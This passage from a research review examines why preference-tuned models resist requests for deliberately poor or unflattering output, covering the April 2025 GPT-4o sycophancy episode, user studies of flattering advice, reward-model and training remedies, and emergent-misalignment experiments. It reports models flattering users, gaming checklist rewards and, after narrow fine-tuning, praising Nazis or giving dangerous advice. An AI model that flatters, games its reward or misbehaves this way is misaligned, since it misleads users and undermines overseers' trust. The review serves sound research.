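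This could reflect a preference for pleasantness, but it could also happen because the instruction loses its influence and the model falls back on its default. *DIAL* (2026) documents such a loss in a general test of steering. The instruction was given once, at the start of a ten-request conversation, and its effect weakened in later turns. The effect also weakened under the paper's proposed method, which trains a model to follow instructions to different degrees, and the score was 0.75 by the tenth turn. A version also trained on requests that followed unrelated conversation stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Some of the fading therefore seems to come from too little training on long conversations, which would affect a request for flowery prose as much as one for plain prose.

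*Style Amnesia* (2025) reports that conversational speech models lost a requested speaking style over several turns but could still recall the instruction when asked, so forgetting does not fully explain the loss. Putting the instruction in the system message, which is meant to govern a whole conversation, did not help.

Tests also have to allow for users changing their minds. In one task in *Drift No More?* (2025), the user first requires a formal academic tone, then asks the model to become slightly more conversational and add a personal anecdote. A model that then relaxes its tone is following the newer request. All these tests use conversations, so they don't measure whether plain wording lasts through a single long document.

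### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

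OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

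OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the figures from user trials look good.

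Few developers have described so openly how relying on user approval made a product worse, and the account fits the theory that optimising for average approval can amplify flattery. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no results that separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the other changes. The episode also concerns default behaviour, and neither account covers what happened when a user asked for a harsh verdict. OpenAI evidently expected the model to remain at least partly steerable, since its first response was to change an instruction.

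Thumbs ratings usually come from the person who wrote the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings make flattery worse, and what happened to GPT-4o is consistent with that. OpenAI did not break the ratings down by what users had asked for, so we don't know whether they also improve the handling of requests for deliberately ugly output.

### Users' ratings of flattering advice

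Experiments with users support OpenAI's suspicion about their ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). The models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

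The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. People who received endorsement became more convinced they were right, by 25% in the live conversations and by up to 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends.

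They still rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, or about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser. Preference tuning on such ratings would favour endorsement, although Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on them.

Unlike the novelist, none of these participants had asked for criticism. Someone who requests a harsh review might rate it more highly than someone who receives one unexpectedly. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they don't show how people would rate a balanced reply.

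Usage data from a single company suggest that flattery varies greatly with the subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude failed to push back, abandoned positions under pressure, gave more praise than was merited or lacked frankness. It found such behaviour in 9% of the conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

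These rates aren't comparable with the 51% from Reddit, because Cheng and colleagues chose posts by people generally thought to be wrong, whereas many of the people who consulted Claude presumably had reasonable plans that deserved agreement. Anthropic's grader was also a Claude model, so it may share some of the faults it was used to detect, though staff checked a small subset of its results by hand.

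Claude flattered users in 18% of conversations where they pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. A novelist who argues with a bad review may therefore get a kinder one without giving any reason for a different assessment. The figures don't establish that pushing back causes flattery, since people may argue more about subjects where Claude already tends to flatter. Anthropic also describes a user who wanted praise for a piece of writing and eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer, while the later Mythos Preview answered that there was too little information to judge.

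Language models may also be lenient when they review professional work. For each of about 9,000 papers submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference, Abdulhai and colleagues compared a review that a detector attributed to a person with one it attributed to a language model. The reviews attributed to models gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for those attributed to people. The paper's abstract puts the gap at a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3. Because both sets cover the same papers, differences in the papers' quality can't explain the gap. However, the conference had forbidden reviewers to generate reviews with AI, and those who broke the rule may already have been less careful or more lenient. The prompts they gave the models are also unknown.

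### Blunt and cynical presets

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities. ChatGPT's current presets include Candid, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Both controls were still available in October 2026, when Komando (2026) wrote in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that most people had never opened them.

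Even the harsher presets are fairly gentle. OpenAI describes Candid on its help page as "direct and encouraging" and Cynical as irreverent but "not hostile". In one sample exchange, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The Candid reply is "Probably, yeah", with an immediate assurance that this isn't a criticism. Efficient comes closest to plain prose, and its reply is that the user is "assuming intent from silence".

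The presets apply mainly to conversation. OpenAI says that when a user requests an email, a social media post or a piece of code, the style should follow the instructions and the context, not necessarily the chosen personality. So the manager may not get a plain notice by choosing Efficient, and the novelist may not get a crueller villain by choosing Cynical.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether these presets change the substance of an answer, such as how many real faults ChatGPT finds in a manuscript. OpenAI says only that they change how the model communicates, not what it can do. Two related experiments suggest this needs checking. Cheng and colleagues varied a reply's tone separately from its verdict and found that endorsement distorted people's judgement about as much in a neutral tone as in a warm one. A cynical preset could therefore give the same flattering verdict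 and do the same harm. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an instruction to sound warm could make a model less accurate, so a setting intended to change only tone may change content too.

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains a different side effect, in which its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained the models to adopt a playful preset called Nerdy, and the reward for that preset tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the rate of goblin mentions was nearly 80 times as high in Nerdy responses as in others.

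OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality. Yet as training continued, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI retired the preset in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never included it, still tended to mention the creatures. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and many of the example answers in its supervised fine-tuning mentioned goblins.

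The case is good evidence of spillover between prompts in a commercial model. Dierking and colleagues had already produced such spillover deliberately, using cultural values. OpenAI could inspect both the reward scores and the outputs during training, so it had more evidence for its explanation than a comparison of finished products would provide. A reward for pleasant answers to ordinary prompts could similarly affect answers to requests for unpleasant ones. However, mentioning goblins is only a verbal habit, and OpenAI did not report whether training on other prompts ever made a preset harder to switch on.

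### Requests that nobody has counted

Public complaints can't fill the gaps in the companies' data. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* contrasts users who say that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever with a reporter's own five tests, which "told a different story". People post about flattery when they notice it and it annoys them, so complaints may exaggerate how common it is. Complaints may also miss the worst cases, because a novelist who mistakes a softened review for an honest one has no reason to complain.

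None of the usage studies measures how often people ask for mediocre essays, ugly pictures or harsh reviews, or how often they get them. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a thousand of them made such a request each week, that would be half a million people, but their dissatisfaction would barely show in figures for all users.

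## Training remedies: rewarding the match to the request and keeping variety

Most remedies for the side effects of preference tuning aim at variety, because researchers have worried more about models that repeat themselves than about models that can't write badly on request. More variety helps a teacher who wants thirty different C-grade essays, but it may not help a satirist who wants an unflattering portrait, since a model can draw many different portraits that are all flattering. Few trials measure whether a remedy lets a model produce a specified unattractive output on request.

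Going by the odds formula, developers can either repair a reward that favours the wrong output or change the training goal so that it magnifies small reward gaps less.

### Pairs of opposite requests

A reward model can do well in training without using the request if the more polished output is nearly always preferred. One way to prevent this is to train it on the same two outputs under two requests that call for opposite choices.

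Suppose one prompt asks for an A-grade essay on school uniforms and another asks for a C-grade one. A reward model compares the same two essays for each prompt, one polished and the other with a drifting thesis and a misused quotation. The polished essay should win under the first prompt and lose under the second, so a reward model that scores essays without using the prompt must get one comparison wrong.

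Let m be the advantage an essay gets for matching the request and g the advantage the polished essay gets for general appeal. The training loss for the pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma(m+g)-\log\sigma(m-g),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With an advantage for matching of m = 1 and an advantage for polish of g = 1.5, the polished essay leads by 2.5 when the teacher wants an A and still leads by 0.5 when the teacher wants a C. The loss is 1.05, and it drops to 0.63 if g falls to zero. For any fixed m, the loss is lowest at g = 0, so training on the pair removes the advantage for polish and keeps the one for matching. Developers would still need ordinary comparisons in the data, because someone who asks for an essay without naming a grade usually wants a good one.

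Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write a large set of such pairs for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors the essay with nutritional facts and history, and the other favors the essay about the food industry's profits. The researchers fine-tuned a small Mistral reward model on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary comparisons, then tested it on new pairs, with the requirement stated either as a short criterion or as a description of the requester's situation.

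They also ran a test much closer to the teacher's request, adding an instruction to ordinary comparisons from two datasets. The instruction began "We are seeking bad examples" and told the model to rate poor responses higher. The last two columns below show how often each model still preferred the response the dataset marked as better, so a lower figure means the model followed the instruction more often.

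| Reward model | Right choice, short criterion | Right choice, situation | Still prefers the better response, Chatbot Arena | Still prefers the better response, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 87% | 75% | 65% | 51% |
| Mistral, after | 99% | 96% | 52% | 29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 75% | 39% | 31% |

The fine-tuned model agreed with 77% of the Chatbot Arena choices without special instructions, so a complete reversal would have lowered that to 23%. The actual reversal was about half complete on Chatbot Arena and about three quarters complete on Preference Bench. This is only a partial success, but the two pineapple essays are both respectable, and if the other training pairs are similar, the model had little training in preferring poor work.

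The method did little harm to general performance. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 82% to 84%, and agreement with ordinary Chatbot Arena choices stayed at about 77%. However, Pitis and colleagues tested only the reward model's scoring and did not use the reward model to train a model that writes.

They also prove that a reward model's error on a comparison is at most its error when given the requester's intent plus the shift in its output caused by inferring that intent incorrectly. Paired prompts mainly reduce the first term. A satirist who types "ugly, hard flash, bad skin" leaves little to infer, but one who types "portrait for a satirical magazine" could still get a handsome tycoon even if the reward model scores explicit requests perfectly.

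### When reversed pairs backfire

Training on reversed pairs can also make a reward model worse. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) made reversed copies of half the comparisons in a public dataset. If the winning response had been the longer one, they added a request for a response "as short as possible" and made the shorter one the winner. Otherwise they asked for the longest possible response. A small reward model trained on the mixture averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, down from 52.0% without the reversed copies. The model could decide the reversed comparisons by length alone, and it came to favour the responses that had originally lost, whatever the prompt. The teacher's pairs could fail in the same way if every C-grade essay in them were short.

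Mao and colleagues propose a remedy that splits each gap in reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. They had found that one highly rated reward model produced much the same gaps when they replaced the prompts with unrelated ones. To find the prompt-free part, d, for a pair of responses, they solve

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x)-d\big)\big]=\tfrac12$$

Here Δr(x) is the gap under prompt x, and the average gives more weight to prompts that are likely to have produced those responses. In the school essay example, the gaps are 2.5 and 0.5. If the two prompts are equally likely, d is 1.5, which is exactly the advantage for polish, and subtracting it leaves +1 under one prompt and −1 under the other. During training, the method prioritizes pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and leaves the rest for later.

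With this method, the score on the mixture recovered to 51.6%. That is still no better than leaving out the reversed pairs, and RewardBench doesn't measure whether the model had learned to prefer short responses when asked for them. The method also prioritized the original examples over the reversed ones, so some of the recovery may have come from less training on the reversed ones.

The results on ordinary data were better. An 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82%. When the researchers used a reward model trained this way to pick the best of 32 answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 36% to 45%. Attending to the request evidently doesn't have to reduce ordinary quality. But Mao and colleagues warn that their split is too inexact to use the prompt-related part as a score by itself, so it isn't yet a clean measure of how well an answer matches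 the request.

### Treating style as a distraction

Some attempts to make reward models attend to the request could make them worse at requests about style. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a good response should reveal what the prompt asked for. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, using four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They treat a small reconstruction error as a good match and add this measure to the reward model's training.

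The decoder ranked an original response above a restyled version with the same facts 87.7% of the time, and accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder was no better than chance at identifying which of two responses people preferred, which suggests it measures something other than general appeal.

The theory behind it assumes that qualities such as length and an agreeable tone are independent of the prompt, which isn't true when the prompt asks for a blunt review. The decoder might still learn to detect bluntness if the training data included many such requests, since all four responses to each would be blunt. Lu and colleagues did find that a safe refusal can look off-topic because it doesn't do what the prompt asked, so they switch the measure off when it disagrees too strongly with the raters. If raters had picked the nicer output over the one requested, that rule could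 switch the measure off when the satirist needs it.

*DynaCF* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. It tests a reward model by neutralising the formatting, length and tone of the preferred response, and treats a large change in the score as a sign that the model relies on a shortcut. This is sensible for a factual question, but the novelist asked for a particular tone, so the score ought to change when that tone is neutralised.

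### Stating the standard for each request

Developers can give the scorer a separate standard for each request, so they don't have to decide in advance which qualities count. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes rewards based on a list of requirements that a language model writes for each instruction. Each item should follow from the instruction, cover one thing and be easy to verify. The list for the notice about the water might require the day, the hours, no greeting and no apology. The list for the C-grade essay might require a thesis that changes between the introduction and the conclusion, and a quotation that doesn't support its point. Neither list includes charm, so a response gets no reward for being charming.

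Models can exploit checklists too. In early trials, some learned to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself. A teacher who asked for a mediocre essay could get a description of one, which might satisfy a careless checker but would be no use to the markers. Do and colleagues used a numerical version of the checklist approach for pupils' essays, with a reward based on closeness to a target score.

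*RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that is given its standard as a plain-language sentence when it scores responses. It is trained on responses ranked according to a stated principle, so a developer could in principle instruct it to favor the essay closest to a C. A reward model may still fail to use the standard it is given. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a direct test of this for models that infer a user's taste from examples of past choices. The test reverses the choices in the examples, keeps the candidate responses the same, and counts how often the model's preferred response changes.

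Another method changes the request to fit the output. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) deals with responses that meet some of an instruction's requirements and miss others. The method reverses the missed requirements so that the preferred response fits the instruction perfectly. If a model writes the notice with an unwanted greeting, for example, the method changes the instruction to ask for a greeting. This makes training data easy to produce, and the paper's 70-billion-parameter model surpassed GPT-4o. But the method can't supply an output that the model never produces. If every essay comes out polished, reversing the requirement for a plain one only creates more requests for polished essays.

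### Choosing unusual outputs to reward

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the reward model alone and change which outputs training compares. Ordinary DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring response in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate a pool of responses to a prompt and score each one with a reward model.
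2. Form an upper group from the responses near the top of the range of scores and a lower group from those near the bottom. With scores from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 30%, the upper group starts at 7 and the lower group ends at 3.
3. Take the most unusual response in the upper group as the winner, and the most common one in the lower group as the loser.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO.

A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it is made of rare words, or if another language model judges it unusual. In one trial, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to invent a person's first name, birthplace and job. The original model named more than one in ten of these people Astrid, and on average 24% of its names, places and jobs were distinct. Ordinary DPO, trained on responses generated during training, cut this to 9%, while the new method raised it to 54%. Nearly all the new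 model's outputs had the required format, compared with fewer than half of the original's, and the score for general quality was the same.

In another trial, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. At a threshold of 30%, the new method gave 75% more variety than DPO, but its reward model score was about 6% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, most often "witness" and "global". The new model's lists contained 58, but the vocabulary was no plainer and included "perspicacious", "ennui" and "luminous".

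Because of the threshold, this kind of training may not help the satirist. If the reward model gives the ugly portrait 2 out of 10, the portrait can't enter the upper group, however rare it is. If a repaired reward model gives it 8 and most of the other portraits are handsome, the method will pick it as the winner because it is unusual. So the training can bring back neglected outputs that the reward model already scores highly, but it can't correct a reward model that scores them low.

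### Separating variety from loyalty to the base model

Slocum and colleagues change the training goal itself. The KL penalty does two jobs at once: it rewards variety and it keeps the model close to its starting point. They give each job its own weight. With a as the weight on variety and b as the weight on staying close, the goal and its solution are

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]+a\,H(\pi)-b\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}}),\qquad \pi\propto\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,b/a}\,e^{r/a}$$

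H(π) is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. H(π, π_base) is cross-entropy, which is high when the model produces outputs that are unlikely under the base model. Setting both a and b to 1/β gives ordinary preference tuning. In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs, ordinary tuning turned an 80% majority among raters into near certainty. Raising a to 1 brings the preferred output's share back to 80%.

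The effect on the satirist depends on the reward. The table below applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the base model produces the ugly portrait 80% of the time and the two portraits' scores differ by 0.5.

| Weights | Ugly portrait's share if the handsome one scores higher | Ugly portrait's share if the ugly one scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 (ordinary, β = 10) | 2.6% | 99.8% |
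| a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | 14% | 96% |
| a = 1, b = 0.1 | 41% | 65% |

Extra variety limits the damage from a faulty reward, but it also reduces the benefit of an accurate one. At the highest variety setting, a satirist who asked for an unflattering portrait would get a handsome one a third of the time, even if the reward model scored how well each portrait matched the request perfectly accurately.

Variety is more useful when there is a way to pick out the right output afterwards. Under the faulty reward, the satirist would need 87 attempts with ordinary tuning, 16 at the middle setting and 5 at the highest to have a 90% chance of getting at least one ugly portrait. The satirist could then choose among the results using a scorer that measures only how well a picture fits a prompt. Some of the older scorers of this kind did well on requests for rough pictures.

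Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model with ordinary DPO and with the new objective, and had each version write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The ordinary DPO version kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. The usual remedy, raising the temperature so that the model picks less likely words, soon produced gibberish. The new objective gave more variety with much less damage because it flattens the odds between whole stories rather than single words. Quality still began to fall at high settings, and the best results came from a compromise. In the two printed examples from the new model, the names and relatives differ, but both stories have an anguished doctor and a gravely ill patient. A request for an unsentimental story would better test whether the model could avoid that mood.

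### Setting how often each kind appears

A developer can also specify the mix directly. Dierking and colleagues, after showing how one-sided training narrows a model, propose an objective with a target for how often each perspective should appear. With q as the target mix and p as the model's actual mix, it is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

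A smaller η holds the mix closer to the target. In the two-portrait example with the faulty reward, a target of half ugly and half handsome with η = 2 would make the ugly portrait's share 35% at β = 10, instead of 2.6%. Stronger tuning would reduce the share further, but never below 27%, which keeps a kind of output from disappearing just because the developer tuned harder.

Dierking and colleagues prove that the new term changes only how often each kind of output appears. Within each kind, outputs keep the relative odds that ordinary tuning would have given them. If the reward model scores attractive faces higher, tuning will still favour the least ugly of the ugly portraits.

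Their practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one LLM judge to decide which prompts the target applies to and another to place each response on a scale between two opposing positions. It compares the target with the mix of positions across all relevant prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt would need too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target while giving ugly portraits to people who wanted handsome ones and vice versa, and only the rest of the reward would discourage that.

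The evaluation is preliminary. In two settings with a Llama 3 model, the method concentrated the model's default responses on the rewarded side of one value dimension and moved their mix on another dimension closer to its target. The researchers leave open whether the method preserves steerability, and suggest combining it with the recognition training that restored steerability in their other experiments.

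When developers have enough examples of the outputs they want, they may not need a new training objective. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the probability of two model outputs matching each other differs from the same probability for two samples of the target data by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the data to the model. A model that fits the data closely enough must therefore have about as much variety as the data, and their survey experiments supported this.

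For the teacher, this has an advantage over methods that only add variety, because a model fitted closely to real C-grade essays learns what those essays are like as well as how much they vary. But the essays are hard to collect, and fine-tuning on poor work could affect how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Remedies for image models

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, correct the reward model's scoring before using it. They noticed that HPSv2.1 gives high scores to glossy pictures, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of an overly glossy picture. They learn a correction in the numerical space where the reward model represents prompts, rather than searching for the right words to add.

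The reward model scores a picture by how closely its representation matches the prompt's. In the first stage, the researchers freeze the image generator and learn a single vector, v, to shift the prompt's representation e:

$$\tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad e_\pm=\mathrm{normalise}(e\pm v)$$

They set ω to 1.5, which pushes the representation somewhat past e₊. In the second stage, they freeze the vector and train the generator on scores computed with the shifted prompt. They report that this stops the generator from drifting toward the look that the reward model scores highest.

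To test it, they wrote DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that name particular facial attributes, art styles, layouts or photographic tones. The table compares Flux Dev before tuning with three versions tuned on HPSv2.1. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Range of art styles | Range of photographic tones | Correct objects (GenEval) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.663 | 6.42 |
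| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.522 | 6.07 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.517 | 5.89 |
| Tuned with the corrected reward | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.636 | 6.45 |

The corrected version kept or increased the original model's range and lost only a little accuracy on objects. Adding a CLIP score to the reward nearly removed that loss. The two ordinary methods scored lower even on the separate aesthetic measure, so their narrower range didn't come with better-looking pictures by that measure.

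This trial comes closer to the satirist's problem than most because its prompts specify the desired tone. In the printed examples, the two ordinary methods returned their usual look when asked for "low key" (dark and shadowy) or "black and white" pictures, while the corrected version followed the request. But the main scores measure how much the pictures in a set vary, not whether each picture matches its prompt, and none of the named tones is ugly. The single vector also applies to every prompt, so it can counter a general bias toward gloss but may not make the reward model favor a hooked nose in one portrait and penalize it in another.

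Flux Krea's developers took a simpler approach, starting from a rawer version of Flux and tuning it to their own taste instead of an average of many people's. In Guo and colleagues' test, it met requests for rough pictures much more often than Flux Dev did, and its ordinary pictures were of about the same quality. The test doesn't show whether the improvement came from the starting model or the team's taste, since both differed. Tuning to one team's taste also still favors some kinds of pictures over others.

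Separate controls for properties such as brightness, sharpness or skin texture would depend less on anyone's taste. A satirist could ask for harsh light without working against a score that penalizes it. These controls would handle the flash and the bad skin more easily than the tycoon's expression, which is hard to reduce to a number.

### Remedies without retraining

Users can't change a model's training, but they can sometimes work around its effects. Zhang and colleagues' remedy for typicality bias is verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with probabilities and draws one at random. A teacher could use it to get C-grade essays with different faults, provided the model can already write one. If every essay it produces is polished, drawing among them doesn't help. The probabilities are also only the model's estimates, and asking for five full essays instead of one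 means generating five times as much text.

For pictures, a user can reverse the usual negative prompt and list "beautiful", "smooth skin" and "soft light" as things to avoid. Because this names the unwanted qualities, it is meant to produce the kind of picture the user asked for, not just more varied pictures. Methods of this kind worked on Flux models only after careful adjustment, and applying them too strongly may spoil things the satirist wanted to keep, such as the likeness or the composition.

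A base model has had no preference tuning. Its tendency to stray would be limited under Kang and colleagues' method, in which a tuned model only chooses among the base model's drafts. But if the tuned model chose the essay it rated highest, it would bring back the preference for polish that the teacher was trying to avoid.

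## Whether training on unappealing outputs harms a model's wider behaviour

The most direct way to get C-grade essays from a model is to fine-tune it on C-grade essays, and a developer could do the same with ugly pictures and savage reviews. Several remedies that reward a model for matching the request also need such examples. But a model that learns to write badly when a teacher asks for it might also become careless, rude or dishonest with other users.

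Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for the extreme form of this problem, in which a model behaves badly in many areas after fine-tuning on narrow, unusual data. The best-known case involved fine-tuning on computer code.

### Insecure code, with and without a request

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model about things unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

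Most later studies reuse eight of these questions. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

In one control experiment, which closely resembles the teacher's request, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but rewrote the users' messages to ask for it, for instance to show to a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers' explanation was that the request gives an innocent reason for the bad code, so nothing in the data suggests that the assistant has bad intentions. If that holds for prose, a developer could train on C-grade essays fairly safely by always including the teacher's request.

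In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later trained GPT-4.1 on the same classroom data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, with a user who is preparing class materials and says the purpose is legitimate, misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. Asked about gender roles, one model answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, so the classroom wording alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, reached only 0.3%.

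If training on C-grade essays had an effect similar to training on insecure code, the standard questions wouldn't reveal it, and teachers would be the users most likely to notice. But the insecure-code results may overstate the danger, because insecure code, unlike a mediocre essay, can hurt whoever runs it.

### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training a model on tastes that most people don't share, with no harmful content in the data, would make it misaligned. The idea came from models that were already misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating. When asked about art and music, they tended to express such tastes.

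*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes how Woodruff picked some unpopular preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest more. Claude then wrote short conversations in which a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant replies with one of these preferences. The preferences covered visual art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere. The settings ranged from casual chat to diary entries and interviews, and the strength of feeling ranged from mild to controversial. In one example, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and it admits to a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In another, it says it is "all about those imposing Soviet-era housing blocks".

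After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the standard questions, and Qwen2.5-32B also became misaligned. The instructions for writing the data included nothing about harm, and nobody had trained or told Claude to misbehave.

Woodruff then varied the data to find out what caused the misalignment. Training on popular preferences, expressed in the same settings and just as strongly, caused notably less of it, so training the model to have opinions was not enough to explain the effect. Woodruff also tested four sets with longer answers that explained the preference, varying both its popularity and how strongly the assistant expressed it. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length. Woodruff concluded that their unpopularity was the cause.

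That conclusion is reasonable, but the model probably also assigns unpopular answers a lower probability than popular ones, so training may have to change it more. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) has the same problem. It describes training GPT-4.1 nano on 200 harmless, correct but scatological answers, such as "dog poo" for something one might find on a pavement. The trained model occasionally gave harmful answers, such as encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products, and did so more often than a version trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. But the training loss, which is higher when the model assigns the target answers a lower probability, started at about 6 for the scatological answers and 3 for the ordinary ones. Both ended near 1, so the scatological answers had changed the model much more. Owain Evans, one of the researchers on the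 insecure-code study, added in a comment that even benign fine-tuning can produce 1% to 2% misalignment on such tests.

A reader of Woodruff's note raised a different doubt, that the model might have learned to give unpopular answers of every kind, some of which happen to be wicked. Selling fake designer handbags, for example, is both a dishonest and an unpopular way to make money quickly. To distinguish between the two explanations, the reader suggested asking the model about views that are unpopular but decent, such as that "follow your passion" is bad career advice.

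### How much the scores can be trusted

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Position*, an ICML 2026 position paper, that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI often claims more than its evidence supports. As one example, they repeated Woodruff's experiment on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, training it on 5,000 conversations about unpopular tastes. They collected 150 answers to each of the eight questions. The judge marked 54 of the 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned. With scatological data like Bostock's, the rate was 4.5%.

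They then scored the answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes again, changing only the judge and the scoring rule.

| Judge and method | Borderline scores included | Borderline scores excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, most likely score | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, average weighted by probability | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 12.9% | 8.0% |

The same answers can look more than three times as bad under one scoring method as under another. Averaging over the judge's possible scores removes the problem with borderline answers, but not the disagreement between judges. Misalignment rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly. Tan and colleagues, for instance, count any answer scoring below 50 for alignment as misaligned, a looser threshold than the usual 30.

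Gupta and colleagues also point out that 5.9% is close to the 4.0% that another team reported after training on insecure code. They suggest treating such rates as a baseline for harmless but unusual data, and checking whether any supposedly dangerous dataset exceeds it. They say they can't tell whether their own result reflects weakened safety training, a general loss of ability or a change of character. Nearly a quarter of the 1,200 answers were too incoherent to count, which makes some general loss of ability likely. They ran no comparison with popular tastes, so their experiment doesn't test Woodruff's claim about unpopularity.

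Automatic judges may have particular trouble with unpleasant language. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a Llama model trained on about 2,000 factual answers that had been rewritten to add swearing but keep the facts. The model became crude and less coherent, but its answers were mostly harmless. An automatic judge gave very low marks to many harmless answers, even after it was instructed to ignore profanity. The author checked the 75 worst-rated answers by hand and found far fewer malicious ones than the scores implied, though there were some, including one that encouraged the user to find a woman who had left.

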